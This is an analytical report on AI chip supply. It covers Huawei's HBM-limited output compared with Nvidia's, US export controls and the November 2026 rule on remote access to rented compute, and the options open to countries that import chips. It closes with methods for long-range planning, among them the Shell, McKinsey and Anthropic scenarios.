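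### From too little memory to weaker chips

Nvidia's lead in total compute is its lead in usable HBM multiplied by its lead in compute per gigabyte of HBM. Epoch AI expects the lead in usable HBM to shrink and the lead in compute per gigabyte to grow.

| Nvidia's output as a multiple of Huawei's, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte | 2.7 | 9 |
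| Total compute | About 200 | About 100 |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 | 32 |

Huawei has 73 times less usable memory in 2026 because CXMT has only just begun to make HBM. By 2028 CXMT should have far more capacity and better yields, but Nvidia will also have much stronger chips. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation up to the Ascend 970 in late 2028, but SMIC's next process is only about 20% denser, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. Both make failures more likely and more expensive. Even if the plan works, the 970 will only come close to the B200, which Nvidia released in late 2024.

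The ninefold advantage in 2028 depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in the Rubin Ultra, its main chip that year, and Nvidia has yet to decide. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. Early reports gave 1 terabyte, and later ones suggested as little as 192 GB because memory is so scarce. With a terabyte and the same processor, the chip would have only a quarter as much compute per gigabyte as the 256 GB version. Nvidia could then make far fewer chips from its HBM, and its lead in total compute might be about 25-fold instead of 100-fold. That is still above the twentyfold gap that Epoch AI reports at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

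Huawei does better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. Bandwidth has improved more slowly across the industry, so a chip that is four years behind has a smaller gap there. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. For running chatbots and agents, which spend much of their time in decode, these figures are probably a better guide than those for peak arithmetic.

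Smuggled memory could raise Huawei's output but would be very unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which raises its output to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would total about 2.7 billion GB, roughly 70% of world HBM production in 2026 under the forecast used earlier. At $15 per gigabyte, it would cost over $40 billion.

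The 2030 case is more plausible, though still optimistic. In it, China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, which is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei makes the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s a year, or 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. China starts only about five and a half times as many HBM wafers as in 2028, so much of the growth in compute depends on the Ascend 980, a chip whose specifications Huawei has not published.

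### Why forecasts of Huawei's output disagree

| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei chips | Share of Nvidia's compute | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 250,000–300,000 | Not given | Only CXMT's HBM is available |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | Under 3% | Output grows from 400,000 in 2025 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | About 4% | Output grows from 800,000 in 2025 |
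| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Under 4% | Huawei also uses foreign HBM and other memory |

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI nearly agree on how many chips China's own HBM can support, and differ mainly over other memory. SemiAnalysis expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI thinks some was left. SemiAnalysis also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference. Huawei later planned to use slower memory in half of its 2026 output, on chips that handle only the part of inference suited to them.

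*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, starts from reports of how many chips Huawei made and assumes rapid growth. Its median figure for 2025 was at the high end of those reports, and McGuire meant the aggressive case to be well above them. But SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI now both estimate 800,000 chips for 2025. The US government had said 200,000. One likely reason for such a wide range is that TSMC had made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei before 2025, in breach of export controls, so an estimate based only on what SMIC could make would miss many finished chips.

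In McGuire's forecast, doubling Huawei's output changes its share by only a percentage point or two, and the share falls to 1–2% in 2027 because Nvidia's chips improve quickly. His aggressive case, in which Huawei makes 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027, may also be impossible with Chinese HBM. At 96 GB each, those chips would need 384 million GB, while Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei's domestic supply would be only about 270 million GB in 2028.

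More optimistic accounts tend to rely on revenue or wafer counts. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and that Morgan Stanley thinks China's domestic AI chip market could reach $67 billion by 2030. Huawei can dominate that market and still produce little compute by world standards. The $12 billion it expects for the year is about a ninth of the sales Nvidia forecast for a single quarter.

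Memory would also be a problem if SMIC reached its goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month. If 30% of dies worked and every wafer went to chips like the 950, SMIC could supply about 26 million chips a year. Giving each one 96 GB of HBM would take 2.5 billion GB, about two-thirds of the HBM forecast for the whole world in 2026. The optimists are right only if memory supply grows as fast as logic production, or if chips can do without HBM.

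### Does denying chips slow China or pay for its industry?

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2026 that American export policy had "already largely backfired", since Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to zero. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's instead, and their engineers learn its software. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI laboratory, had tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia's, even though Huawei sent engineers to help. It then optimised its V4 model for Ascend chips and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI thinks this could start a cycle in which demanding users expose faults for Huawei to fix, much as American laboratories have done for Nvidia.

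SMIC also seems to benefit. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) argues that sanctions have given it a captive market, and reports that it used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that its profit more than doubled in the third quarter and that 90.8% of its revenue came from China. But its unexpected growth that quarter came from chips for power management, storage and control, so these profits are weak evidence of how many Ascends it can make.

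David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that chip controls did not create China's push for self-sufficiency. In *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), his testimony to the Senate, he says that the push is older than the controls, and that China came to lead in solar panels, batteries and electric cars without facing comparable ones. This is good evidence that Beijing would support Huawei even without the controls, but they could still have sped up the effort by giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

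Denying Nvidia chips to China reduces its compute immediately, while any boost to Chinese chipmaking comes later. McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. While memory supply limits Huawei's production, the absence of Nvidia lets Huawei charge more but not make many more chips. Prices for its 950PR reportedly rose by about 20%. The extra profit can pay for new fabs and better designs, but these take years.

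Also, selling chips would create dependence only if Beijing allowed it, and in 2026 Beijing held back purchases of the H200. Patel and colleagues think Chinese leaders would use American chips to fill the gap and keep investing in domestic production until it caught up.

Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, propose a compromise. The United States would allow sales of chips about as good as the best that China can make in commercial quantities, but would limit the number so that it kept perhaps eight or nine times as much compute as China. The H200 would probably not qualify, because it is more powerful than Huawei's 910C. Nvidia could compete with Huawei under this rule, but China would not automatically get access to Nvidia's improved chips.

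The cap would be hard to calculate. Suppose China has 2.8 million H100e, as ChinaTalk estimates, and the United States has ten times as much. A rule that let the ratio fall to nine would allow sales of about 310,000 H100e. If China actually had twice that much compute, the ratio would already be five, and the rule would allow no sales. Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge this difficulty and suggest deciding in advance which kind of error would be worse.

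The case for denying China chipmaking tools is stronger than the case for denying it chips. A chip provides compute for a few years, while a tool can make chips for much longer and help Chinese engineers improve their processes. Feith thinks tools may be the most important export-control issue. He complains that American companies can still sell them to China from offshore sites, and that Dutch and Japanese suppliers sell China tools, parts and servicing. He supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to align their rules with America's. If they refused, the bill would apply American rules to foreign products that use American technology.

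Tool controls also create customers for Chinese substitutes. SiCarrier, a toolmaker linked to Huawei, has raised $2.8 billion. But a new toolmaker has to match many years of work by ASML and its suppliers. China still had no commercial EUV machine in late 2026, seven years after the United States and the Netherlands began to coordinate on keeping the machines out of the country. For the rest of this decade, the delay to Chinese chipmaking probably matters more than the extra investment in Chinese tools.

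Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that the value of delaying China depends on when AI becomes decisive. If AI that far surpasses people is a few years away, holding China back until then could give the United States a lasting advantage. If it is distant, strict controls mostly reduce American companies' sales and help Chinese competitors grow. Brookings favoured looser controls because it thought AI progress had plateaued by February 2026. That premise was wrong, since progress was very fast in the following months, but the argument about timing still holds. On Epoch AI's projections, controls would hold China to a small fraction of Nvidia's output if the decisive period came before 2029. If it came well into the 2030s, the industry that China built in response to the controls would matter much more.

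### What could overturn the projections

A working Chinese EUV machine would let SMIC print denser chips with fewer exposures. In October 2026, a Shanghai start-up showed a prototype EUV light source that produces 15 watts and, the company says, has 90% Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts mass production of the source three to five years away, between late 2029 and late 2031. ASML's commercial sources produce several hundred watts, and a weaker source exposes wafers more slowly. A complete machine also needs very precise mirrors and moving stages. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) and *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* (Tom's Hardware) are similarly cautious. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

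China is further along with older lithography. By July 2026 it had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the kind SMIC relies on, for limited commercial use, according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. If the machines work reliably, SMIC could expand even if ASML stopped selling to it, but they wouldn't give SMIC the transistor density of TSMC's processes.

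Faster growth in HBM would have a more immediate effect. CXMT has the money for it, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion, up 613% in a year (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, *Global Times*). Part of that increase came from higher prices for ordinary memory, which also give CXMT a reason to keep making it. CXMT could begin mass production of HBM3E in 2027 (*CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, Tom's Hardware). If CXMT made twice as much HBM in 2028 as Epoch AI expects, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would still be about 2% of Nvidia's. The forecast would have to be wrong by something like a factor of ten to overturn the conclusion for that year.

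Huawei's long-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers of SMIC's transistors could match the density of a much finer process. Huawei reports that its first LogicFolding phone chip, in 2026, fits 54% more transistors into the same area. It also reports 41% lower power use and a 13% higher peak clock speed, but Epoch AI notes that Huawei measured these at different settings, so a phone can't have both at once.

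AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would. If the manufacturer stacked dies without testing them first, about half of the phone stacks would have two good layers, but only 1–2% of the large stacks would. Testing dies before bonding avoids most of this waste, though bonding can still fail. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding equipment, so China can buy it. At Besi, a leading maker of these machines, China's share of sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

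Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia is expected to stack logic made on TSMC's 1.6 nm process in 2028. LogicFolding could therefore change forecasts for the 2030s, but probably not those for this decade.

Models that need less memory bandwidth could matter sooner. DeepSeek's V4 has up to 1 trillion parameters but uses about 37 billion to generate each token. At one byte per parameter, the chips serving a single user read about 37 GB per token instead of up to 1,000 GB. The saving is smaller when they serve many users at once, because different requests use different parts of the model. Huawei's very large clusters suit this design, since they can spread the model's parts over many weak chips.

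If such models performed well on chips with ordinary memory, Huawei could make many more chips without waiting for CXMT's HBM. Epoch AI points out that the same advances would help Nvidia, which is also short of HBM. Huawei would probably gain more at first, because it has much less HBM. It would then need many more logic dies from SMIC. According to Liang and Li, 15 chipmakers are already competing for SMIC's capacity.

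## How do export rules affect third countries and rented computing?

A Chinese company that can't get enough chips from Nvidia or Huawei can rent them abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company can use Nvidia chips in a data centre outside China over the network. The chips never enter China, so a rule about where chips may go doesn't stop the company from training a model on them.

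Until November 2026, the United States restricted what Chinese companies bought abroad but mostly not what they rented. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, concluded in 2009 that selling access to computing power was not an export, and repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports guidance from May 2026 that any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to buy advanced chips, wherever that company is located. A Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba would therefore have needed a licence to buy B300 chips, but not to rent them from a Malaysian company.

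Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built a business on this difference. TechSpot reports that it used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia, then sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. US officials also suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Sending restricted chips to China without a licence was illegal even while renting was allowed. Speedmatrix had a similar arrangement in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, where it ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited by Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

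The rental trade is probably larger than direct sales. New American rules left about 300 megawatts of data-centre capacity in need of new tenants in late 2026. That is enough for 108,000 B300s, or about 405,000 H100 equivalents by the bit-width method. This is about five times the compute of the H200s that Nvidia sold to China in its third quarter, and a little under half of the compute that Huawei is expected to produce in the whole year. The estimate is rough because some of the capacity may have been empty or held older chips.

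### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to control the spread of AI compute to nearly every country at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on 15 January 2025, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Treatment |
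|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 close partners | Japan, Britain, Germany, Taiwan | No national cap |
| Most other countries | Malaysia, India, Poland, the Gulf states | 790 million TPP each for 2025–2027, about 50,000 H100s |
| Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Licences normally refused |

The cap was small for a country that wanted to host data centres. It would have allowed about 13,000 B300s, which need only 37 megawatts. But several kinds of buyer could get chips outside it:

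- **Small buyers** could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*. They only had to certify the purchase first.
- **National validated end-users** were companies that BIS had approved to build in a particular country. Each had its own allowance, rising to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, and Bureau of Industry and Security guidance confirmed that it did not count against the country's cap.
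- **Universal validated end-users** were companies from the United States and some partner countries. They could build in most of the world under a single authorisation, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. However, they could place no more than 25% of their AI compute outside the partner countries, according to the regulation's text on CustomsMobile, and no more than 7% in any one country there.

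A country like Malaysia could therefore have hosted far more than 50,000 H100s, as long as approved companies owned most of them. The rule also covered some renting. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, buyers in partner countries had to promise for certain shipments not to pass the chips on to other countries, even by renting out access.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that industry and partner governments had protested. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

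### Agreements with the Gulf states

After dropping the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration negotiated with individual countries. The Gulf states had money and cheap energy, and wanted to become large hosts of AI compute. They still needed licences under a 2023 rule, so Washington could offer to grant them.

| Recipient | Announced or reported in May 2025 | Licensed by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
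| G42, United Arab Emirates | 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |
| American companies in the Emirates | 400,000 a year | For Microsoft, the equivalent of 60,400 A100s |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent |

The figures for the Emirates come from Reuters' description of a draft agreement that gave a fifth of the chips to the Emirati company G42. Deliveries started from a very low base. In November 2025, Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s running in the Emirates. Measured by TPP, that is about 6,800 H100s, well under 1% of the compute in 500,000 GB300s. More chips have probably arrived since, but the licences covered much less than had been announced. G42's licence was for about a third of its reported yearly share.

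These agreements gave the United States more control than a general cap would have. It could attach security conditions to each licence and delay the next licence if the recipient broke them. But recipients couldn't plan far ahead, because the announcement of a number of chips didn't give them the right to buy that many.

### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department released a rule aimed directly at rented computing. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect three days later and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

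Its broadest part applies to data centres in any foreign country. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or to their subsidiaries. If a data centre takes on such a customer after its chips have arrived, the operator needs a licence. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will decide each application individually. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, are exempt.

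"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 H200s, or 200 B300s, which would fill almost three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A Chinese company could do useful work below this limit. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H200s, so 760 H200s could repeat the run in about five months. But that pace would be far too slow for a company trying to keep up with the leading laboratories in 2026, which use over a million H100e each.

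A company can only partly avoid this limit by splitting work between data centres. Sites that share resources and balance work as a single system count as one, so spreading a training run over ten linked sites doesn't help. The company could still run separate experiments, or serve different users, at ten unconnected sites. Tang and Tran (2026) report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that export-control specialists suggest thresholds may need to be ten times lower to catch this kind of splitting. Lower thresholds would mean monitoring ordinary customers more closely.

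The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. The official text cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need these licences, but the exemption requires monthly reports, according to Stan.

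Another part of the new rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC. Foundries and packaging companies already have to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to show this when the designer is located or headquartered in a country where AI chips require a licence. TSMC's earlier production of Ascend dies for Huawei showed that restricted chips can get through, but the stricter checks seem likely to also affect honest designers in Singapore and Malaysia.

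Chinese companies may still be able to rent chips inside the United States. The new licences cover exports and transfers abroad, and Tang and Tran explain that foreign use of American data centres raises separate legal questions. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services.

It is also hard to predict how strictly officials will apply the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told The Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted publication. Commerce now has to process the licences. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could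 still change the rule.

### An operator in Johor and a university that rents from it

Malaysia has more to lose than most countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing brought in RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026.

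Suppose a Malaysian company has 5,000 B300s in Johor. A Chinese company rents 1,950 of them, other customers rent 2,050, and 1,000 are idle on average. In early November, Nvidia was asking cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026), so Nvidia would have accepted this arrangement. Under the new rule, the Malaysian company can rent only 200 B300s to Chinese companies unless it gets a licence.

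Under the earlier assumptions, the operator spends about $113 million a year, mostly on loan repayments. The table is based on an assumed rent of $4 an hour.

| Case | Chips rented | Yearly income | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 4,000 | $140 million | $28 million profit |
| No licence and no new tenants | 2,250 | $79 million | $34 million loss |
| Break-even | 3,210 | $113 million | None |

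To break even, the operator needs new tenants for about 960 of the 1,750 chips it has to take back. In late 2026 it could probably find them, because B300s were still renting for well over $4 an hour. In a glut it might not find enough, and the rule could bankrupt it.

Expanding would be harder, because the operator needs a licence to import another 1,000 B300s even if every customer is Malaysian. Each month of waiting costs it about $2.3 million in lost rental income. A nearby American cloud company can import the same chips without a licence. Lenders may also charge the Malaysian company more for the added risk, raising its cost per hour. The operator's safest choice might be to stop owning chips and lease its building to an American cloud company.

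A Malaysian university that rents 64 H100s from this operator doesn't need a licence. It might benefit at first, because the operator has unused chips and may offer a discount. The university pays about $1.3 million a year at the March 2026 rate, so a 20% discount would save it $260,000 a year. But the university may have to answer more questions about who uses the machines, especially if it works with a Chinese university.

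Over several years, the university would probably be worse off. If the operator can't get new chips, the university has to keep using old ones or switch to another provider. American clouds in Malaysia could expand freely, but their list prices for an H100 were about $7 an hour in September 2026, or $3.9 million a year for 64. A long contract would cost less, but probably still more than the specialist provider charges. The university would also need a licence to buy its own chips. The Diffusion Rule would have let it buy 64 H100s after a simple certification, but the official summary of the November rule lists no exemption for small orders.

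Malaysia's government has partly accepted the rule. Its trade minister said operators should comply, and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had formally explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The government also asked what the rule meant for operators that sell services to third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The main disagreement remains unresolved because the five-country licences apply only to non-American companies.

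### Where the world's AI compute is

Most countries have very little AI compute. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, about 75% of the computing power was in the United States and 15% in China in early 2025, leaving 10% for all other countries. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's machines, so the exact shares are uncertain. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres, and that American and Chinese companies ran over 90% of the centres that other organisations used for AI work.

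National programmes have added some capacity, but it is small by comparison. India's government offers researchers and start-ups about 38,000 accelerators at a subsidised price of less than $1 an hour. India has more than a sixth of the world's people, but even if all these accelerators were as powerful as H100s, they would provide only about 0.2% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. The European Union plans up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five such sites using only B300s would have as much computing power as 1.25 million H100s, a quarter of what Google alone owned at the end of 2025.

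### Four responses for countries without a chip industry

| Response | What the country pays for | Who could cut off its access |
|---|---|---|
| Host foreign clouds | Land, electricity, often tax breaks | The cloud company or its home government |
| Buy a national cluster | Everything | The United States, when the country needs new chips or parts |
| Share a cluster with neighbours | Part of the cost | The United States or the host country |
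| Use Chinese chips | Weaker hardware and new software | China; the United States could also impose penalties |

Hosting brings in the most hardware for the least public money, but it doesn't guarantee local users access unless the government negotiates for it. A 100-megawatt data centre holds about 36,000 B300s, so reserving 2% of them for local researchers would provide about 720 chips. The reported Emirati deal similarly allocated a fifth of the chips to a local company. Countries without spare electricity have little to offer in such negotiations.

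Buying a cluster makes sense for work that can't go to a foreign company, such as military or medical projects. At $75,000 per chip, 10,000 B300s cost $750 million. With interest, maintenance and electricity, the total comes to about $225 million a year for five years. A country would then need to buy new chips to stay current, and countries named in the November rule would need another licence.

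Sharing a cluster helps most when each country's own chips would sit idle much of the time. Suppose three countries each buy 1,000 B300s and use them 40% of the time. An hour of useful work costs each country $6.42. A shared cluster of 1,500 chips could do the same work at 80% use for $3.21 an hour. The countries would have to agree on a site and on who gets priority, which may be why the best example, JUPITER, belongs to the European Union's existing supercomputing programme. Southeast Asian countries might do best to put a shared cluster somewhere the chips can be exported without a licence.

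Chinese chips are a weak alternative for now. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei Ascends, and the government withdrew the statement within a day. The United States had just warned that using Ascends anywhere could violate its export rules. Huawei also can't make enough chips to meet demand in China, and 3,000 of its best 2026 chips would provide only about as much computing power as 400 Nvidia B300s. If Huawei has chips to spare in the 2030s, they will be a much more attractive option, and threatening to use them would also give countries more influence in Washington.

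Most countries would probably benefit from combining hosting with a modest cluster, either their own or shared. The cluster keeps essential work running if a foreign provider leaves, and hosting provides more compute than most governments can afford.

### Does licensing protect security or entrench dependence?

The security argument is that a Chinese laboratory can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns. According to the official text, such models could support weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that China had exploited the loophole for years. If Chinese companies did rent roughly 400,000 H100e abroad, controls on sales alone did not cover a large part of the compute available to them.

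There is still a good argument for allowing some renting, because a cloud company can see how much compute a customer uses and end its access at any time, while nobody can recall a chip from China. Tang and Tran also warn that tighter limits on renting could push companies towards buying hardware, including through smugglers. Chinese companies' large orders for weaker RTX cards suggest that some demand can shift in this way. However, renting gives the United States leverage only if it is willing to cut customers off, and a laboratory that loses access keeps the models it has already trained.

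Enforcement is another weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls assume someone can check who uses chips after a sale, but don't provide a way to do it. Operators now have to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, 2026). The risk of lawsuits should discourage established companies, but it would do less to stop a front company set up to close as soon as anyone investigates it.

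Critics see licensing as a way to keep other countries dependent on the United States. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) draws on a two-day workshop with experts from industry, universities and government, and concludes that high costs and export controls shut smaller economies out of shaping AI. This is evidence of what those experts believe, not a measurement of the effect. Akimitsu uses older research in political economy to explain how a country that controls an input others can't replace can deny it to them and collect information from the trade it controls. The November rule lets the United States deny access through licences and collect information through required reports and customer checks.

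The limit on renting to Chinese companies has a stronger security case than the five-country licences, because it targets large amounts of compute and leaves small customers alone. The licences burden a Malaysian company that has only Malaysian customers while exempting its American competitors, which pushes ownership of the region's compute towards American companies. American clouds are probably less likely to divert chips, but BIS could still reduce the harm by exempting small purchases by universities and setting a deadline for its licence decisions. The exemption would need a limit low enough to stop smugglers from splitting large orders among many front companies.

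Dependence also limits how far a country like Malaysia can resist. It can refuse to enforce limits on non-American investors, but it can't make the chips those investors need. The rule also lists possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status under American export controls. Tang and Tran note that each added monitoring requirement gives countries another reason to want their own compute. Most of them will still have to buy American chips for several years to get it.

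## Which methods suit long-range planning for chip supply?

A country that imports its AI chips has to commit money to data centres before it knows what the supply or the export rules will be. A company that signs a five-year lease or builds a fab faces the same uncertainty. Planners have five main methods for making such choices.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it usually fails |
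|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative scenarios | Research on the main actors and forces | A few stories about the future, without odds | Managers pick a favourite, or change nothing |
| Component models | Ranges for capacity, yield and prices | A range for total output, with probabilities | Linked inputs look independent, and some events are missing |
| Expert or crowd forecasting | Precise questions and many people's estimates | A probability for each event | Accuracy falls as the horizon gets longer |
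| Wargames | Players, a starting position and rules | A record of choices and their consequences | There are few games, and the players aren't the real leaders |
| Robust decision making | Candidate plans, a model and wide ranges of assumptions | The conditions under which each plan fails | The model leaves out whatever causes the failure |

### Shell's scenarios and McKinsey's

The oil company Shell made narrative scenarios famous in the 1970s, when Pierre Wack led much of the work. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) describes two failures that came before that success. Wack's team in France first combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether the government would open up the oil market, into a grid of four futures. The grid produced only simplistic strategies that conflicted with one another. Shell then wrote four scenarios for the whole group, which varied economic growth,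 oil taxes and competition from coal and nuclear power, but top managers found nothing in them to act on.

The next set worked better because Wack's team studied what each of the main actors wanted. For example, Iran's oil reserves would start to shrink after about five years, so Iran would gain more from higher prices than from pumping more oil. The planners concluded that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to producers. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that they called business as usual implausible in 1973, and that an oil embargo followed within months.

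Wack also separated what was uncertain from what was "predetermined". Heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, means high water downstream several days later. Chip supply has similar delays. A fab whose construction starts after 2026 will add almost nothing to output in 2028, whatever happens to demand. Good scenarios for 2028 would all include that limit and vary only what can still change.

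McKinsey's *Generative AI*, which seems to date from 2024, gives three scenarios for wafer demand in 2030. They differ mainly in how quickly people adopt AI. The base case assumes that the average smartphone user makes ten basic requests a day and that companies take 18 years to reach 90% adoption. The conservative case assumes half as many requests and 28 years, while the accelerated case assumes 50% more requests and 13 years. McKinsey converts this use into computing operations, and then into chips and wafers. Generative AI would need an extra 1.2–3.6 million wafers a year at 3 nm and finer, which would take three to nine new fabs. It would also need 5–21 million memory wafers, which would take four to 18 fabs.

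Wack called scenarios of this kind "first-generation" because they put numbers on an obvious uncertainty. In all three cases, AI is something people consult many times a day, and none is built around agents that work on their own for hours. McKinsey limited the cases to what the industry could plausibly deliver, so even the highest can't show how bad a shortage might get.

McKinsey's numbers soon became outdated. Based on companies' plans at the time, it expected capacity for 15 million wafers a year at 7 nm and finer in 2030. SEMI's 2025 forecast reaches 16.8 million in 2028. Under the rough assumptions used earlier for plants outside Taiwan, AI chips needed almost a million logic wafers a year by late 2026. They would pass McKinsey's conservative figure for 2030 during 2027, though some of those wafers are coarser than 3 nm. McKinsey did expect memory to need more new fabs than logic, which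 fits the shortage that followed.

McKinsey advises semiconductor leaders to consider which of three scenarios they "believe in". This is a common misuse of scenarios. A company that picks one has a forecast with no probability attached, and ignores the risks it could have seen in the other two. Shell had a related problem. When its planners offered three scenarios, managers tended to take the middle one as a best guess, so since 1989 Shell has usually written two.

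Scenarios are hard to score for accuracy because they don't come with probabilities. Shell's 1973 success is impressive, but the company had produced 34 rounds of global scenarios by 2013, so some were bound to resemble what happened. In a 1977 scenario, President Carter's moral leadership restores confidence. Wilkinson and Kupers, both former Shell employees, report that top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s and that the programme nearly ended at least three times. The business magazine strategy+business describes how scenario planning, which once took years of research, shrank to workshops of three or four days, after which people went back to business as usual.

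### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) uses scenarios to argue for a policy. In one scenario, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese laboratories from training models on the outputs of American ones, and American models are 12–24 months ahead in 2028. In the other, the United States leaves loopholes in the controls or loosens them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

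This design can show how a policy might lead to an outcome, in enough detail for readers to check the steps. For example, the second future depends partly on Chinese companies renting American chips abroad. The United States restricted those rentals six months after Anthropic published the scenarios, so that step has become less likely.

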